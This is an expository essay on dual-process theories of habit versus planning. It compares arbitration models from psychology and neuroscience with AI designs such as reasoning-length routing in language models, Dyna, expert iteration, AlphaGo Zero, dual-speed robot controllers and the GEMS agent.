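The test kept one circuit and replaced the activity everywhere else with activity from a slightly altered prompt. It shows which connections are enough for a task, but not whether the other task would survive their removal. This may be one reason the results look cleaner than those of Li and Subramani. Another is that Kisako and colleagues counted connections instead of whole components. Two circuits can use different connections that run through the same component, and removing that component would disrupt both. The two studies partly agree about arithmetic, because addition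 was the only task for which Li and Subramani found large components that mattered mostly to one task. Removing the components found only in the addition circuit eliminated 95% of the model's accuracy on addition, compared with 25% on other tasks.

### The controls an ablation study needs

A convincing version of the invented experiment would include more rows and another ability, such as grammar, that should depend on neither part.

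| Part disabled | Familiar questions | Planning questions | Grammar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| A | 88% | 55% | 89% |
| Random components, matched to A | 87% | 85% | 88% |
| B | 60% | 86% | 89% |
| Random components, matched to B | 86% | 84% | 88% |

The random ablations must remove the same number and types of components as the targeted ablation, since losing a feed-forward network may do more damage than losing an attention head. The researcher should repeat them many times and report the spread, because one random choice may happen to be harmless.

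The researcher also tests grammar to avoid mistaking a general-purpose part for a planning part. If removing A also lowered the grammar score to 58%, the researcher could conclude only that planning and grammar both depend on A.

Planning questions and familiar questions may differ in difficulty even if the network answers both equally accurately before the ablation. It may get planning questions right by a narrow margin and familiar ones by a wide margin, so a small disturbance would affect planning first. To control for this, the researcher can add increasing amounts of random noise to the whole network and choose questions on which both abilities decline at the same rate. The questions should also match in length, wording and, as far as possible, how much of the answer is already in the prompt.

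Cross-task tests need several tasks of each kind. If part A is necessary for planning a route but not for planning a schedule, it is specific to routes rather than to planning in general. The researcher should also use one set of questions to find the parts and another to measure the damage. The report should include every ablation tried, not just the two with the most selective effects.

Finally, the researcher can try the whole procedure on a network with a known structure, such as Path-Lock Expert, which has a separate feed-forward network for each of its two modes but shares attention between them. If the method doesn't find the division between the feed-forward networks, or finds an equally sharp one in the attention, it is not ready to use on an ordinary language model.

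## Finding what decides which system acts

Two controllers will sometimes select different actions, as when a driver habitually turns left but plans to turn right. Psychologists call the process that settles such conflicts arbitration. A theory of two controllers predicts little unless it includes a rule for arbitration that states in advance when each should control behaviour. Without such a rule, the theory's defender can wait for the result and then attribute any flexible action to the planner and any rigid one to habit.

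The rule must also take little computation to apply. If an arbiter had to work out the consequences of deliberating before every choice, habits would no longer save any time. Something else would then have to decide whether the arbiter's own deliberation was worthwhile, and so on without end. Kool and colleagues raise this regress against some of the main proposals.

### Trusting the more certain controller

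In their 2005 paper, Daw and colleagues proposed that the value of each action comes from whichever controller is more certain of it. In their model, each controller stores a range of possible values for an action, with a probability for each. The variance of this range measures the controller's uncertainty:

use the planner's value if Var_planner < Var_cache; otherwise use the cached value

Uncertainty here means not knowing an action's value, rather than randomness in the reward. An animal that knows pressing a lever brings a reward exactly half the time is certain of the value of pressing it.

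The controllers are uncertain for different reasons. The planner may have an inaccurate map, and it has to simplify its search. The model represents this simplification as noise that builds up with every step. Reading a cached value adds almost no noise, but cached values improve slowly because information about reward moves back only one step at a time.

Daw and colleagues simulated a rat that had to press a lever and then enter a food tray. The planner's and the cache's value estimates began equally uncertain, but the planner's soon became more certain because it could use each new experience to update the values of all the actions. With more training, the gap narrowed. Neither controller's estimates became fully certain, because the simulated world could change and old experience gradually became less relevant. The lever press was two steps from the food, and the noise added by the extra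 search step eventually made the planner's estimates less certain than the cache's. Control then passed to the cache, and devaluing the food no longer reduced pressing. For entering the tray, which was one step from the food, the planner's estimates remained more certain.

The rule therefore explains why Adams's rats formed habits with long training and some other rats did not. When the simulated rat could perform two actions for two foods, it had less recent experience of each, so the planner kept its advantage. This might also help explain why de Wit and colleagues could not produce habits through practice, as their snack experiments used two foods. The evidence about the tray is weaker, because although real rats still entered it less for a devalued food after extensive training, the difference was significant only when researchers pooled normal rats with two groups that had brain lesions.

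The rule avoids the regress but saves no computation, because both controllers must finish computing before the arbiter can compare them. Practice would then never speed up choices, yet rats pause less at choice points as they learn a maze.

### Weighing better information against delay

Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, proposed an arbiter that decides before the planner starts. They assume that planning reveals an action's exact value but takes time. The animal deliberates about action a only if:

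VPI(a) > R × τ

VPI is the value of perfect information, the amount by which knowing the true value of action a would improve the choice on average. R is the reward per second the animal has recently been earning, and τ is the number of seconds deliberation takes. The product Rτ is the reward the animal gives up by stopping to think.

Information improves a choice only by changing it. Suppose a rat's cached values are 0.60 for going left and 0.50 for going right. The rat is sure about left, but there is a 20% chance that right is truly worth 0.80 and an 80% chance that it is worth 0.425, for an average of 0.50. Deliberation therefore has a 20% chance of making the rat switch to right, which would gain it 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20. The expected gain from deliberating is 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04.

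If the rat has been getting reward at a rate of 0.02 per second, deliberation is worthwhile as long as it takes less than two seconds. If deliberation takes one second, it stops being worthwhile once the rat gets more than 0.04 per second elsewhere.

Suppose further training reduces the chance of a reversal to 5%, while the average value for right stays the same. The expected gain from deliberating falls to 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01. This is less than the 0.02 the rat still loses by thinking for a second, so it acts on its cached values, and devaluing the food will not immediately change what it does. In this account, habits grow with experience because deliberation becomes less likely to change the rat's choice.

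Daw and colleagues' rule can give the same result with these numbers. The variance of the cached value for right falls from 0.0225 to about 0.005, so a planner with a steady variance of 0.01 would have control at first and lose it later. The two rules disagree if the cached value of left is 0.90. Right can be worth 0.80 at most, so Keramati and colleagues' rat has no reason to deliberate about it, however uncertain its value is. Under Daw and colleagues' rule, the planner still supplies the value of right at first, because the cached value is too uncertain.

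Keramati and colleagues compared the predictions of both rules with those of an older account by Dickinson, in which an action stays goal-directed only while the animal experiences that responding more brings more reward. The table lists the predictions for extensively trained animals.

| Available actions | Greater certainty | Gain against delay | Experienced link to reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action | Habit | Habit | Habit |
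| Two actions, different outcomes of equal worth | Goal-directed | Goal-directed | Goal-directed |
| Two actions, different outcomes of clearly unequal worth | Goal-directed | Habit | Habit |
| Two actions, the same outcome | Either | Goal-directed | Habit |

Experiments support the first two rows, where all three accounts agree. Keramati and colleagues knew of no experiment that had tested the last two rows with both actions available at once.

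They also simulated outcome devaluation after 40 or 240 training trials. The agents trained for 40 trials were still deliberating and changed their behaviour at once. Those trained for 240 had stopped deliberating after about 100 trials, and at first they continued as before. But the test gave no rewards, so the average reward gradually fell, and the agents gave up less reward by taking time to deliberate. The cached values of the two actions also moved closer together, which raised the value of information. Eventually the agents began to deliberate again and changed their behaviour. The rule therefore predicts that a well-trained animal will start to respond more slowly some time after the devaluation, which experimenters can test.

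The arbiter avoids a regress because it uses a short formula and information that the habit system has already stored. But the cached values don't change when an experimenter announces that gold bars now reduce a person's earnings, so the announcement does not prompt the arbiter to start the planner. Yet most of the people whom Vázquez-Millán and colleagues tested adjusted after such an announcement. Keramati and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not explain how instructions affect arbitration. The model's assumption that the planner has perfect information also fails at the start of a new task, when the planner may have as little information as the habit system.

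### Following the controller that has predicted well

Sang Wan Lee, Shinsuke Shimojo and John O'Doherty proposed a cheaper measure of uncertainty in 2014. Their arbiter keeps a record of how wrong each controller has recently been. Ding (2025), in *Core Reinforcement Learning Computations Underlying Distinct Behavioral Strategies*, gives the calculation for the model-free controller:

Ω ← Ω + η × (|RPE| − Ω)

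reliability = (RPE_max − Ω) / RPE_max

RPE is the reward prediction error, and the vertical bars mean that only its size counts. Ω is a running average of these sizes, η sets how quickly it changes, and RPE_max is the largest error so far. If the largest error has been 10 and the recent average is 2, reliability is 0.8.

The planner's reliability depends on state prediction errors, which measure how surprising each new state was. *Prefrontal meta-control incorporating mental simulation enhances the adaptivity of reinforcement learning agents* applies the same kind of arbitration to artificial agents and defines this error as 1 minus the probability that the planner's map assigned to the state that followed. If the map assigned that state a probability of 0.9, the error is only 0.1.

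The two reliabilities then shift control gradually. Kim, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty in the arbitration*, write the rule as:

rate of change of P_MB = α × (1 − P_MB) − β × P_MB

P_MB is the weight given to the planner. The rate α moves control towards the planner and falls as the model-free controller becomes more reliable. The rate β moves control towards the model-free controller and depends on the planner's reliability. If α stays at 0.3 and β at 0.1, P_MB settles at 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75.

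Lee and colleagues tested the rule with a task in which people made two choices in a row to reach coloured tokens. In some periods only one colour was worth anything, which made rewards harder for a model-free learner to predict. The researchers also varied how often each choice led to its usual next state, either 90% or 50% of the time. Consistent with the rule, choices looked more model-based when model-free predictions were poor and when transitions were predictable.

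Kim and colleagues extended the task by offering 24 people either two or four options at the second choice. People generally planned more when they had four options, although the researchers had expected the extra options to overload the planner. They fell back on model-free control only when they had four options and the transitions were also unpredictable. In scans of 22 participants, activity in the inferior prefrontal cortex followed the reliability of the two controllers, though the signal was weaker with four options. Since this evidence comes from scans alone, the region is only a candidate for the arbiter.

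This arbiter itself requires little computation, but in the fitted model the planner keeps calculating values even when it has little influence. Kim and colleagues recognise that this would cancel much of the benefit of a habit, and suspect that in everyday life the planner eventually stops doing so.

An arbiter could work with even less information. *The role of training variability for model-based and model-free learning* proposes one that counts how many situations are new and how many match a recent one. New situations raise the planner's weight and familiar ones lower it. If both counts start at one, two new situations and eight familiar ones would give the planner a weight of 3 / 12, or 0.25. Habits would then take over simply because a practised task contains few new situations.

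### Learning whether planning pays

Kool and colleagues propose that people learn the worth of each controller from the rewards it earns in a given task. Planning also carries a cost, which covers its effort and the other uses of the time and attention. In its simplest form, the rule is to plan if:

average reward from planning − cost of planning > average reward from model-free control

The arbiter is a kind of model-free learner. It chooses between the two controllers by looking up their stored values, so it does not have to deliberate about which one to use.

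To test this, the researchers needed a task in which planning earns more reward, which it does not in the original two-step task. In their version, each trial begins with one of two pairs of spaceships. In each pair, one ship always flies to the red planet and the other to the purple one. Someone who finds a large reward on the red planet should choose the ship that goes there from whichever pair comes next. A model-free learner strengthens only its preference for the ship it just took, so it learns nothing about the other pair.

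At the start of each trial, participants learned whether the rewards on that trial would be multiplied by five. Their choices were more model-based when the stakes were high. To test whether people simply try harder whenever more money is available, the researchers also raised the stakes in the original task, where planning hardly increases earnings. Higher stakes did not change how model-based choices were in that task.

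Multiplying a reward by five does not make either controller's predictions more accurate, so rules based only on certainty or reliability cannot explain the result. Keramati and colleagues' rule could explain half of the result if the arbiter multiplied its cached values by the stakes. In the trained-rat example, the gain from deliberating would rise from 0.01 to 0.05, while the reward lost to a second of thought would stay at 0.02. But that rule assumes planning always provides perfect information, so it would also predict more planning in the original task.

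Ding found more support for reliability. In two online samples, people's reliance on planning varied with the model-free controller's errors about reward and with the planner's errors about both states and rewards. Ding also tested cost-benefit theories and found no support for them, but added those tests after the fact, so they are weaker evidence than an experiment that changed the stakes directly. The two accounts are also compatible, since a controller's reliability helps predict how much reward it will earn.

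If people learn how useful planning is, experience in a setting where it helps should make them plan more afterwards. Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When models matter* with 140 psychology students, using the task with two pairs of ships. In the first 125 trials, one group saw the same pair as on the previous trial 80% of the time, so repeating a successful choice usually worked. For the other group, the pair switched 80% of the time, so they often had to apply what they had learned from one pair to the other. Nobody told the students about this difference. Both groups then completed 125 identical test trials, in which the pair repeated half the time.

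In the test, the fitted weight w averaged 0.79 in the alternation group and 0.67 in the repetition group, a modest difference of 0.4 standard deviations. This is good evidence that past experience affects planning, because both groups were doing the same task when the researchers measured w.

Held and colleagues also examined directly how each outcome affected the next choice. They expected the alternation group to carry more of what they learned from one pair to the other, but the groups did not differ reliably. The evidence for learned planning therefore rests on the fitted weight, which can change for reasons other than planning.

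The repetition group also tended more strongly to choose the same ship again regardless of reward. Held and colleagues note that frequent alternation may have prevented such habits from forming. The students may therefore not have learned that planning was worth the effort. In simulations, planning was only weakly related to earnings even when the pairs alternated often (r = 0.17), so the students' earnings gave them little evidence that planning helped.

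### Who decides how long a language model reasons

Language models need arbitration too, because a chain of thought takes time and computation. In the simplest arrangement, the user chooses thinking mode, direct mode or a level of effort in between, so the network needs no arbiter of its own. Path-Lock Expert, which has separate feed-forward networks for the two modes, works this way.

A service can instead use a router, a separate program that reads each request and sends it to a faster or a slower model. OpenAI introduced one in ChatGPT with GPT-5 in August 2025. A developer can train a router on records of which earlier requests the slower model answered better. Like the arbiter that Kool and colleagues propose, such a router estimates the benefit of deliberation from past results, without first solving the problem.

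The model can also learn to decide for itself as it writes. During reinforcement learning, the developer can subtract a cost for length:

reward = C − c × n

If the reward is C − cn, where C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, n is the number of tokens, and c is the penalty per token, longer reasoning increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than the added penalty. This resembles Keramati and colleagues' comparison, with tokens in place of seconds, but the network does not need a component that makes it, because training can strengthen whatever writing habits earned the most reward.

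Wang and colleagues' results for Qwen3-8B show how such a penalty would work. Suppose the penalty is 0.04 per 1,000 tokens. The table compares thinking mode with direct mode on their two mathematics tests.

| Test | Gain in accuracy | Extra tokens | Cost of extra tokens | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 0.39 | 7,340 | 0.29 | +0.10 |
| MATH500 | 0.10 | 3,420 | 0.14 | −0.04 |

With this penalty, the model should think about the contest problems and answer most of the easier ones directly. If the penalty were 0.02 per 1,000 tokens, it should think about both kinds of problem, and if it were 0.06, it should think about neither. How much a model reasons therefore depends on both the problem and the penalty its developer chose.

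Qwen3-8B already wrote 2.6 times as much on the harder test in thinking mode, and 4.2 times as much in direct mode. The length of its answers therefore followed difficulty to some extent even when the user had asked for no extended reasoning. But difficulty does not reliably predict whether reasoning will help. The models that Yang and colleagues tested gained from reasoning in mathematics but not in history, where the answer often depends on whether the model has learned a fact. A good arbiter would therefore choose a short answer for a history question even when the question is hard.

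An experimenter can check for this by having a model answer each question many times in both modes and measuring how much thinking improves its accuracy. The router, or the model itself, should choose more reasoning for the questions with larger gains. It should also do better than a random rule that uses the same total number of tokens, and better than a rule based only on the question's subject. As a further test, based on the stakes experiment, the experimenter can tell the model that some questions count five times as much. If the model weighs the benefit of reasoning against the computation it requires, it should reason longer on those questions only where reasoning helps.

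### Why a sliding scale does not settle the number of systems

A model that can write any amount of reasoning needs something to determine when it stops, but it does not need a second controller. De Neys's uncertainty threshold, for example, would work equally well in a single process.

Gradual change is also compatible with two controllers. Daw and colleagues suggest that a planner could search part of the way and use cached values for the rest, comparing uncertainties at each step to decide whether to continue. Keramati and colleagues' simulated planner searched three steps ahead and then used the habit system's values. In Lee and colleagues' rule, the planner's weight can take any value between 0 and 1. All three theories have two controllers but allow behaviour between pure habit and full planning.

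A service that routes each question to one of two separately trained models does contain two separate systems, but both models may still compute their answers in the same way. If a single network sets the length of its own reasoning, then even reasoning longer exactly when it helps would be evidence only of a good stopping rule, not of two separate systems. Only ablation, which disables parts of the network, could show whether short and long reasoning depend on different parts.

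## Building two controllers and training one from the other

Engineers can also build two controllers into a system from the start. A quick controller can act while a planner is still working, and engineers can train the quick controller on the planner's results. Because they know which parts the system has, it is useful to compare with brains and ordinary networks.

### Dyna and imagined practice

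In 1990 Richard Sutton introduced Dyna, a design in which a learned map trains cached values. Sutton, in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, sets out a loop that the program keeps repeating:

1. Decide whether the next experience will be real or imagined.
2. Start from the current state if it is real, or pick a state if it is imagined.
3. Choose an action. The world supplies the next state and reward for a real action, and the map supplies them for an imagined one.
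4. After a real experience, correct the map.
5. After either kind, correct the stored values using the reward prediction error.

Sutton tried this in a maze of 6 by 9 squares with a reward only at the goal. Without imagined steps, the program learned only one more step of the route on each trip, working back from the goal. With 100 imagined steps for every real one, it had generally found the shortest route by its fourth trip.

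Dyna plans, but it chooses each action by looking up stored values. The abstract of *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting* states that "no planning intervenes between perception and action". How flexible the program looks depends on how much it has imagined since the world changed. Suppose the corridors in the rat's maze have swapped rooms. The map now links left to a corridor worth 5 and right to one worth 10, but the stored values at the junction are still 10 for left and 5 for right. With a learning rate of 0.5, imagining each turn once brings both values to 7.5, and imagining each a second time brings them to 6.25 and 8.75. A rat that worked like Dyna would go left if tested at once, but right if it first rested long enough to imagine each turn twice. An experimenter might call the first choice a habit and the second a plan, although the rat looked up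 stored values both times.

How much imagined practice helps depends on how accurate the map is. In one experiment, Sutton blocked the short route after 1,000 steps and opened a longer one. Versions of Dyna that stored a value for each action found the new route after about 800 steps, while a version that stored its policy separately earned almost nothing more. In another experiment, he opened a shortcut and left the old route open. Only a version with a bonus for actions it had not tried recently found the shortcut, because nothing led the others to test whether their maps were out of date. The bonus also made that version waste some moves while nothing was changing.

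### Expert iteration

Board games such as Go and Hex have far too many positions for a program to store a value for each. In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) used a neural network as the quick controller and a search as the slow one. They modelled the pair on System 1 and System 2 and tested it on Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing stones and each tries to connect two opposite edges of the board.

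Their search simulates 10,000 continuations before each move. It returns more often to moves that have done well so far, and finally plays the move it has tried most. Expert iteration links this search to the network in a cycle:

1. The current network plays against itself to produce positions.
2. The search, guided by the network, analyses each position.
3. A new network learns to copy the results of the search.
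4. The new network becomes the guide for the search, and the cycle starts again.

The network learns what share of the simulations the search gave each move, as well as which move the search chose. If the search tried move A 6,000 times, B 3,500 times and C 500 times, the network learns to give them probabilities of 60%, 35% and 5%. In an early test, a network trained this way was about 50 Elo points stronger than one that copied only the chosen moves, although the two predicted those moves about equally well. Elo is a rating scale on which a lead of 400 points means roughly ten wins for every loss.

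In the second step, the network guides the search by adding a bonus to each move's score:

bonus = 100 × P(a) / (n(a) + 1)

P(a) is the probability that the network gives to move a, and n(a) is the number of simulations that have tried it. The rest of the score is mainly the share of those simulations that ended in a win, which lies between 0 and 1. A move with a probability of 0.4 starts with a bonus of 40, so the network's probability dominates the score at first. After 99 simulations of that move the bonus is 0.4, and after 3,999 it is 0.01, so the score then depends mainly on the share of wins.

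Before the cycle began, Anthony and colleagues trained a network on the moves of an unguided search. The network won 87 of 162 games against that search without running any simulations. A search guided by the network beat the unguided search in 97% of games, whereas an unguided search with twice as many simulations won only 56%. Later in the cycle, networks playing alone comfortably beat guided searches from earlier in training. The final program was also tested against MoHex 1.0, a version of the program that had won every Computer Games Olympiad in Hex since 2009. It won 75% of the games when both used 10,000 simulations.

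### AlphaGo Zero with and without its search

DeepMind independently developed the same method for AlphaGo Zero, with about 100,000 times as much training computation. DeepMind (2017) reports that the program started from completely random play and then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated a human champion. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the search uses a probability for each move and an estimate of the chance of winning, both from a single network.

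With the search turned off, the program plays the move its network ranks highest. A contributor to the forum thread *Is AlphaZero any good without the tree search* puts AlphaGo Zero's rating without search at about 3,000, roughly 100 points below an early AlphaGo that had beaten the professional player Fan Hui. With search, AlphaGo Zero reached about 5,200. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) gives similar estimates for KataGo, a later Go program. KataGo's network alone rated about 2,738, the level of a weak professional. Eight simulations per move raised this to 3,063, and 512 raised it to about 4,500, more than 600 points above the best human player. The higher figures assume that ratings from games between versions of KataGo carry over to games against people.

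These programs show algorithmic separation, because the search works out consequences using the rules of the game, while the network responds to the position in a single pass. That pass may include some look-ahead, as in the chess networks. The structural separation in AlphaGo Zero is one-way, because the network still plays well without the search, but the search needs the network to evaluate positions. The Hex program's two parts are closer to independent, because its search also plays simulated games to the end and would still work without the network as the weaker, unguided search.

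### Robots that run at two speeds

A robot needs new motor commands many times a second, and a large model cannot produce them that fast. Many designers therefore pair a vision-language model, which interprets images and instructions, with a smaller network that controls movement. *ZimaBlue* (2026) names this as the main benefit of separating slow reasoning from fast execution. The table gives approximate updates per second.

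| System | Slow part | Fast part |
|---|---|---|
| Helix | 7 to 9 | 200 |
| Hume | 4 | 90 |
| HiRT, RoboDual and OpenHelix | 1 to 5 | 20 to 50 |
| NebulaVLA | 10 | 20 |

The figures for Helix come from *Leap-VLA* (2026), those for Hume from *When to Ask for Help* (2026), the third row from *UniFS* (2026) and the last from *NebulaVLA* (2026). Helix's slow model has 7 billion weights and its fast one has 80 million. The slow model sends the fast one a single fixed-length list of numbers. With eight updates a second from the slow model, the fast model issues 25 commands for each list, so it can correct a slipping grip while the overall instruction stays the same.

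The fast part of such a robot carries out the slow part's current goal, so it is not a habit system. It works much as practised keystrokes carry out a decision to log in. If the user cancels the task, the slow part sends a different list and the movement changes. *Fast and Accurate* (2026) criticises earlier designs for making the fast system depend on the slow one's output. Its own system, EMS, is closer to two controllers with an arbiter. Two models can each turn what the robot sees into actions, and a small switching module chooses between them using feedback as the robot moves. Another system, System Switch, hands a decision to the slower model whenever the fast one reports low confidence. *When to Ask for Help* notes that the benefit depends on how well that confidence matches the fast model's actual accuracy.

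Some "dual" systems have much less separation than the name suggests. Fast-in-Slow uses the last layers of its large model as the fast part and refreshes the slow part's output once every four steps. The whole system runs at 21.9 steps a second, so the slow output refreshes about 5.5 times a second, with no independent slow process running in between.

Independent parts also have drawbacks. The slow part's message may describe a scene that has since changed, and *UniFS* notes that a larger gap between the two parts' rates makes this worse, while a smaller one gives up the gain in speed. Separately trained parts also cannot learn from each other's errors as one network can. Recent designs try to reduce these problems. In *D²-VLA* (2026), an adapter updates the slow model's latest output with current images. *Leap-VLA*, from November 2026, splits one model into a slow half and a fast half and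 gives the fast half a measure of how old its information is.

### An agent with a store of habits

In *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-Like Agents*, Bao, Yang and colleagues (2026) built all three parts of the psychological theory into GEMS, a system that controls a simulated person doing household tasks in a 3D environment.

The habit system in GEMS is a list of cues paired with actions, such as touching one's head when thinking hard. The researchers collected 571 of these pairs from questionnaires, studies and datasets about habits. A language model picks the pairs that suit a character and gives each one a strength between 0 and 1. When something in the character's situation is similar enough to a cue, GEMS retrieves the paired action. If several cues match, GEMS is more likely to choose habits that are stronger and match more closely.

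The goal-directed system is a language model that proposes three actions. The same model then serves as a map, predicting what would follow from each action, and scores the outcome by how well it meets the current goal. It also evaluates the habitual action, if there is one. An arbiter combines the results:

U(a) = w_G × Q(a) + (1 − w_G) × H(a)

w_G = ρ × (1 − F)

Q(a) is the goal-directed score of action a, rescaled to between 0 and 1. H(a) is the action's habit strength, which is 0 if no habit suggests the action. ρ is the character's general preference for goal-directed control. F rises from 0 towards 1 as the character becomes more stressed, depleted or mentally loaded. GEMS takes the action with the highest U.

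Suppose a character with ρ at 0.5 is cleaning the house. Wiping the table has a goal-directed score of 0.8 and a habit strength of 0, while sitting on the sofa has a goal-directed score of 0.1 and a habit strength of 0.6. If F is 0, wiping the table scores higher overall, by 0.40 to 0.35. If the character is tired and F is 0.4, w_G falls to 0.3 and sitting on the sofa scores higher, by 0.45 to 0.24. Sitting there would still score higher, at 0.42, even if it had become worthless, so it would meet the definition of a habit.

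Bao and colleagues asked people which of two sequences of behaviour seemed more human. In written descriptions, 35 of 53 people chose GEMS over a version without habits, as did 28 of 41 in videos. When GEMS was compared with records of real human behaviour, people chose it in 43% of comparisons in text and 46% in video. With so few judgements, these last two results are compatible with either no difference or a clear advantage for the real people.

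They also removed parts of the system and had another language model score the results. Adding habits made behaviour seem more natural, and adding the arbiter improved naturalness, coherence and fit with the character's personality. When a character started out stressed, depleted or mentally loaded, habits made up 53% of its actions with F in the formula and 37% without it. Giving a rival system the same store of habits without the arbiter raised its score only from 70.5 to 72.3 out of 100, compared with 88.2 for GEMS. The timing of a habit evidently matters as much as having it. But raters were judging whether the behaviour was believable, so a convincing script with no controllers could have earned the same scores.

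GEMS also gives the character its habits at the start, and nothing the character does creates new ones or changes their strength. This simplification means the researchers don't have to model how habits form. Adams's experiment could not be run in GEMS, because a habit would be as strong after 100 repetitions as after 500.

### How deliberation turns into habit

Older programs did learn their quick responses. Soar, which John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom described in 1987, acts on if-then rules. When its rules do not settle what to do next, it creates a subgoal to decide, often by searching ahead. It then stores the answer as a new rule, a process called chunking. The "if" part contains the features of the situation that the answer depended on, and the "then" part contains the answer. In a similar situation later, the rule applies at once, without a search.

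ACT-R, a theory of human thinking developed by John Anderson, has a related process that merges two rules used one after the other. Someone new to a program may want to save a file, recall that the command is Control-S, then press those keys. With practice, a merged rule that contains the recalled fact leads straight from wanting to save to pressing the keys. This rule passes one of Dickinson's criteria, because a person who no longer wants to save will not press the keys. It fails the other, because it will still produce the same keypress after an update gives Control-S a different function.

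Animals seem to chunk movements as well. Ann Graybiel's laboratory recorded cells in the striatum of rats learning to run a T-shaped maze. At first the cells were active throughout the run, but with training they became active mainly around its start and end, as if the run had become a single unit. Amir Dezfouli and Bernard Balleine reported in 2013 that people form such units in a two-step task. Suppose a player in the space version takes ship A, picks the left-hand alien on the red planet and finds treasure. On the next trip ship A lands on the purple planet, and the player picks the left-hand alien again, although it is a different one. A player who repeats rewarded sequences will look partly model-free even if a planner selected the sequence.

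Developers can deliberately train a language model to give answers directly that it previously reached by reasoning, which is a form of distillation. They let the model reason, delete the reasoning, and train the model to produce only the final answer. In 2024 Ping Yu and colleagues at Meta found that this worked for several tasks, including ignoring irrelevant or biased material in a question and judging the quality of answers. It failed for school mathematics problems, where the retrained model did no better than the original when neither wrote out steps.

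Models can still learn to do some arithmetic without written steps. Yuntian Deng, Yejin Choi and Stuart Shieber, also in 2024, removed the steps a few at a time during training instead of all at once. A small model, GPT-2, learned to multiply two nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy without writing any steps, while ordinary training on direct answers failed beyond four digits. These models are now very old, so the experiments are a better guide to which tasks are hard to compress than to what current models could do.

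A likely reason is the number of dependent steps, since a network answering directly has to fit them all into its fixed number of layers. How much a network can learn from search also varies between games. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) describes MuZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that learns its own map. MuZero did better with its search than without it throughout training, even though the network was continually learning from the search. Longer searches helped much more in Go than in the video game Ms. Pacman. In such cases practice improves both controllers, because a better network also guides the search better, and the network alone never does as well as the network with search.

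Tasks whose answers keep changing are hard to distill into direct answers for a different reason. A learned answer, like a cached value, goes out of date when the world changes.

### Two processes from pressure to keep one simple

Designers chose the division of labour in all these systems. In *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2024) let the division develop through training. They applied the minimum description length principle to an agent's own behaviour. Under this principle, the best explanation of data takes the least information to write down, counting both the explanation and whatever it fails to predict.

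The agent has two networks of the same design, which receive the same input. A default policy, π₀, proposes probabilities for the possible actions. A control policy, π, can revise them and always has the final say. Training maximises:

E[R] − λ × (L(π₀) + L(π | π₀))

E[R] is the expected reward, and λ sets how much simplicity matters. L(π₀) is the complexity of the default policy, which the researchers limit by adding noise to its network so that it retains only what is useful. L(π | π₀) is the penalty for departing from the default, measured by the extra information needed to describe the control policy to someone who already knows the default. Suppose the default goes left with a probability of 0.9 and right with 0.1. A control policy with the same probabilities needs no extra information, while one that reverses them needs 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.9), or about 2.5 bits.

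The most efficient arrangement is for the default policy to store common behaviour and for the control policy to override it when it would be wrong. In one simulation, a cue indicated which of two places the agent should go to, and one place was cued more often in training. The complete agent could reach either. When the researchers removed the control network, the agent went only to the more common place, whatever the cue. The default network had received the cue but had learned to ignore it. People with damage to the front of the brain make similar mistakes, heading for familiar places when asked to go somewhere else.

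The model also reproduces the effect of long training. Agents with more training took longer to stop an action after the researchers broke its link to reward, because the default policy had come to favour the action and the model penalised departures from that policy. Removing the default network shortened this delay and made behaviour more flexible, while removing the other network made behaviour more rigid.

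The default policy learns by predicting what the control policy will do. Moskovitz and colleagues compare this to the action prediction errors in the mouse striatum. But the default policy copies the probability that the control policy gives to every action, not just the action taken, much as the Hex network copies how the search divides its simulations among moves.

On the two-step task, the control policy looked model-based and the default looked model-free, but only with carefully chosen settings. Across much of the tested range, both networks showed a mixture of the two patterns, and either pattern could appear in either network. This matches the untidy results from people and animals, but it also means the principle does not predict a clean division between planning and cached values.

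It also does not explain why there are two networks, because the researchers supplied them. But training determined what each one did, which is still informative, since earlier systems of this kind needed a designer to withhold information from the default policy by hand.

### What separate parts make possible and shared parts undo

When the two controllers are separate, an engineer can change one and predict what will happen to the other. Bao and colleagues could delete the store of habits from GEMS and still have an agent that pursued goals. A robot's designer can replace the motor policy, for example to suit a new arm, without retraining the vision-language model, as long as the new policy can use the same messages. The two parts can also run on different computers.

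A shared component limits these benefits. In Path-Lock Expert, some reasoning still leaked into direct mode, perhaps through the attention that both modes use. In AlphaGo Zero, the network that proposes moves also guides the search. If the network gives the winning move a probability close to 0, the search may hardly examine that move and so fail to correct the mistake. During training, DeepMind added random noise to these probabilities so that the search might try any move. The Hex program's formula makes the search try every available move at least once.

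GEMS has no such safeguard for its planner. One language model proposes the actions, predicts their results and scores them. If the model wrongly treats a cupboard as containing food, it will propose opening the cupboard, predict a meal and give the action a high score. The proposal, prediction and score will agree because they all rest on the same error.

Training one controller from the other creates a similar dependence even when they share no parts. A network that copies a search also copies the search's mistakes, so agreement between the two is weak evidence that a move is good. The better the copy, the harder it is to tell from behaviour which controller made a choice. To find out, an experimenter would have to collect positions where the search picks a different move from the network's first choice, and see which one the program plays.
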